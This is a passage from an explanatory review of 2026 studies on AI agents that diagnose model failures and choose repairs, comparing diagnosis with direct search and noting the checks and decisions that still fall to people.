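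If one of those diagnoses had happened to pass, the same 30 fixed cases would have seemed to confirm it, even though the repair and the value of 12.7 would have been identical. Verifying an answer can correct many kinds of mistake, so its success is weak evidence of which kind the model was making.

The chart case has a milder form of this problem. One of its supported diagnoses was that the model made calculation errors, which would suggest giving it a calculator. Transcribing and zooming might help it calculate, but they would also help a model that misread the numbers. The gain would be stronger evidence for the diagnosis if the repair mainly fixed the questions the diagnosis identified, and an equally elaborate repair aimed at something else did not.

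### Weaknesses in the evidence for EvalRx

By default, EvalRx tests a diagnosis on the same questions that suggested it. Suppose that, by chance, the classifier gets most of the Friday reviews in the exploration set wrong. The agent finds this pattern, writes a diagnosis about Fridays, specifies the test in advance and runs it on the same reviews, which confirm the diagnosis. Specifying the test in advance stops the agent from changing it after seeing the outcome, but the agent has already seen the errors that largely determine that outcome. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction doesn't solve this problem because it adjusts only for the number of tests.

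Liu and colleagues tried fresh data for this stage in pilot runs, but that left too few examples of each type of failure for most diagnoses to pass, so they dropped the stricter design. They still compared the final repairs on unseen questions, which makes the accuracy gains more trustworthy than the diagnoses.

The repaired models were also small or inexpensive. Three of the four language models had between two and four billion parameters, and the largest models in the image and sound tests had 30 billion. Greater size alone doesn't seem to remove the benefit. Over six tasks, a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model gained 14.1 points on average, compared with 7.9 for the smallest Gemma. However, a current frontier model may already do what these scaffolds add.

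The most important missing comparison is with an agent that skips diagnosis and uses the same budget to try repairs. Scaffolds that verify answers or transcribe charts are fairly standard, so this agent might have found them just as quickly. Liu and colleagues list this comparison as future work.

### Diagnosis against direct search

Other studies from 2026 have made comparisons of this kind, mostly with prompts and scaffolds. The closest match is *Diagnosis Before Recovery* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which tests an agent that does household chores in a text-based simulation. When the agent fails, it can try up to three recovery methods in order. One version searched 400 sequences of these methods. The other first diagnosed that the agent kept attempting impossible actions, then searched only the 40 sequences suited to that problem. On 134 new tasks, the version with the diagnosis solved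 133 and the version without it solved 132. The diagnosis made the search ten times smaller but didn't measurably improve the result.

Wang and colleagues also tested the diagnosis separately from the means of acting on it. The agent solved 53 of the 134 tasks without help, 52 with only the recovery instructions based on the diagnosis, and 58 with only a shortlist of 12 sensible actions at each step. With both, it solved 119. An agent told that it has been attempting impossible actions evidently still needs help finding possible ones. The shortlist came from a scoring rule designed for this type of failure.

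David, Mulian and colleagues (*Semantic Feature Analysis*, 2026) compared diagnosis with five search methods, giving each the same budget in dollars. Their diagnosis system reads records of earlier runs, uses a decision tree to find what distinguishes successes from failures, and adds instructions to the prompt without trying out alternatives. Across four benchmarks and three budgets, it scored 12.4 points more than the unmodified agent and between 2.8 and 7.7 points more than the search methods, though its lead over two of them was too small to rule out chance. The benefit was clearest when runs were expensive. On research tasks that cost about 22 cents per run, a budget of $6.98 was too small for any of the search methods to find a better prompt, while diagnosis raised accuracy from 70.0% to 75.2%. On a document retrieval test, one of the search methods won at every budget.

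David and colleagues also tested variants of this system. Withholding the features that the software had extracted from the runs lowered accuracy by 3.0 points on average, so the explanation contributed something. But discarding rules from decision trees that predicted failure poorly on held-out records lowered accuracy by 5.9 points on average, so some explanations that failed a reasonable test of their accuracy still led to useful corrections.

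Zhou and Cheng (2026), in *What Should the Reflector See?*, let a small Qwen model rewrite its own prompt for 20 rounds on each of five benchmarks. The average gain was 8.0 points when the model was given its failures and 1.4 when it was given no examples. When it wrote new prompts blindly but tested them on a few questions before keeping one, the gain was 4.5. Most of the advantage of learning from failures comes from one mathematics benchmark, where accuracy rose by 33.7 points. On the other four, the average gain was 1.5 points with failures and 2.5 with blind rewriting and testing. The prompt based on failures fixed 37 mathematics answers and broke three, but on graduate-level science it fixed 14 and broke 19. The methods ran for the same number of rounds but did not use equal amounts of computation.

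A direct search without diagnosis may do nearly as well if it is allowed many attempts. In *DecompGym* (2026), agents designed algorithms for large optimisation problems. Agents given a diagnosis of each failed attempt solved 963 of 972 cases within three attempts. Agents without one needed ten attempts to solve as many, and by then those with diagnoses had solved 970. The diagnosis helped most when a judge had rejected the method itself. The next attempt then passed the check on its method in 42 of 44 cases, compared with 40 of 101 for agents that started again without a diagnosis.

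The evidence on repairing weights comes from models that researchers damaged on purpose. In *Can an LLM Repair a Language Model in Weight Space*, Bolla, Upadhayula and colleagues (2026) altered parts of five small models and let a language model choose a repair after looking at outputs and numerical summaries of the weights. When the damage affected two types of component, the repairs it chose raised average accuracy from 24.89% to 71.25%, exactly matching a fixed script. On another fault in a small Pythia model, the language model's repair reached 65.62% and a fixed formula reached 66.15%, while a blind search with the same number of evaluations stayed at 0%. Most of the recovery seems to come from the mathematical operation the researchers supplied, which removes a suspicious direction from the weights.

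### What the repairing agent needs to see

Even when records of failures help an agent, the benefit may come from having more text in the prompt. *MetaShare* (Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested this with agents that rewrite their own software and share records of which changes helped or hurt. On a programming benchmark, the agents scored 45% with true records of harmful changes, 38% with shuffled records of the same length, and 28% with no shared records. The true content was therefore worth about seven points. The comparison is imperfect because the version without records also lacked other parts of the system, and some agents switched to a different language model during the experiment.

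A diagnosis can also leave out information that the agent needs. In *Meta-Harness* (2026), an agent improved the software around a text classifier. Giving it written summaries of earlier runs in addition to their scores raised median accuracy only from 34.6% to 34.9%, while access to the full records of those runs helped far more. *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026) found that replacing failed examples with counts of each failure type lowered performance by 8.8 points. In *MemSteer* (2026), however, an agent's memory system improved more when feedback contained a diagnosis as well as the evidence for the right answer. It seems best to give the repairing agent both the diagnosis and the failures themselves.

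The diagnosis also has to be right. *BenchTrace* (2026) asked agents to notice a failure, find the step where it happened and explain the cause. Agents that did all three correctly were more likely to avoid the failure later. Agents that found the right step but didn't explain the cause correctly were, if anything, less likely to avoid it. In a small pilot with ordinary software bugs, *DistDebug-Bench* (2026) found that good diagnoses mostly reduced the resources needed for repair, and that a bad diagnosis was worse than no diagnosis.

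### The work left for people

People still have to do several things before and after an agent runs:

- Supply questions with known answers, or a program that can tell whether a task succeeded.
- Check the tests that agents write. The errors in six of ProbeAgent's 20 environments came to light only because researchers looked.
- Provide the repairs to choose from. Wang and colleagues fixed their list of recovery methods in advance, and Bolla and colleagues supplied the operation that changes the weights.
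- Set the limits. Someone has to decide how large a gain must be and how many broken cases are acceptable. Breaking five answers to fix 22 may be fine when sorting words and unacceptable in medicine.
- Approve changes to the weights and decide whether to put a repaired model into use.

They also have to make sure the tests use the right model. *Repairs for Whom?* (2026) compared ways of selecting repairs for an agent with seven billion parameters. When a larger model stood in for the agent, it took twenty trial runs per repair to select repairs as well as one run per repair with the agent itself.

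Testing costs money even when no person is involved. The study by David and colleagues cost $946 in total, including $124 for analysing the failures and $515 for checking the results on held-out tasks.
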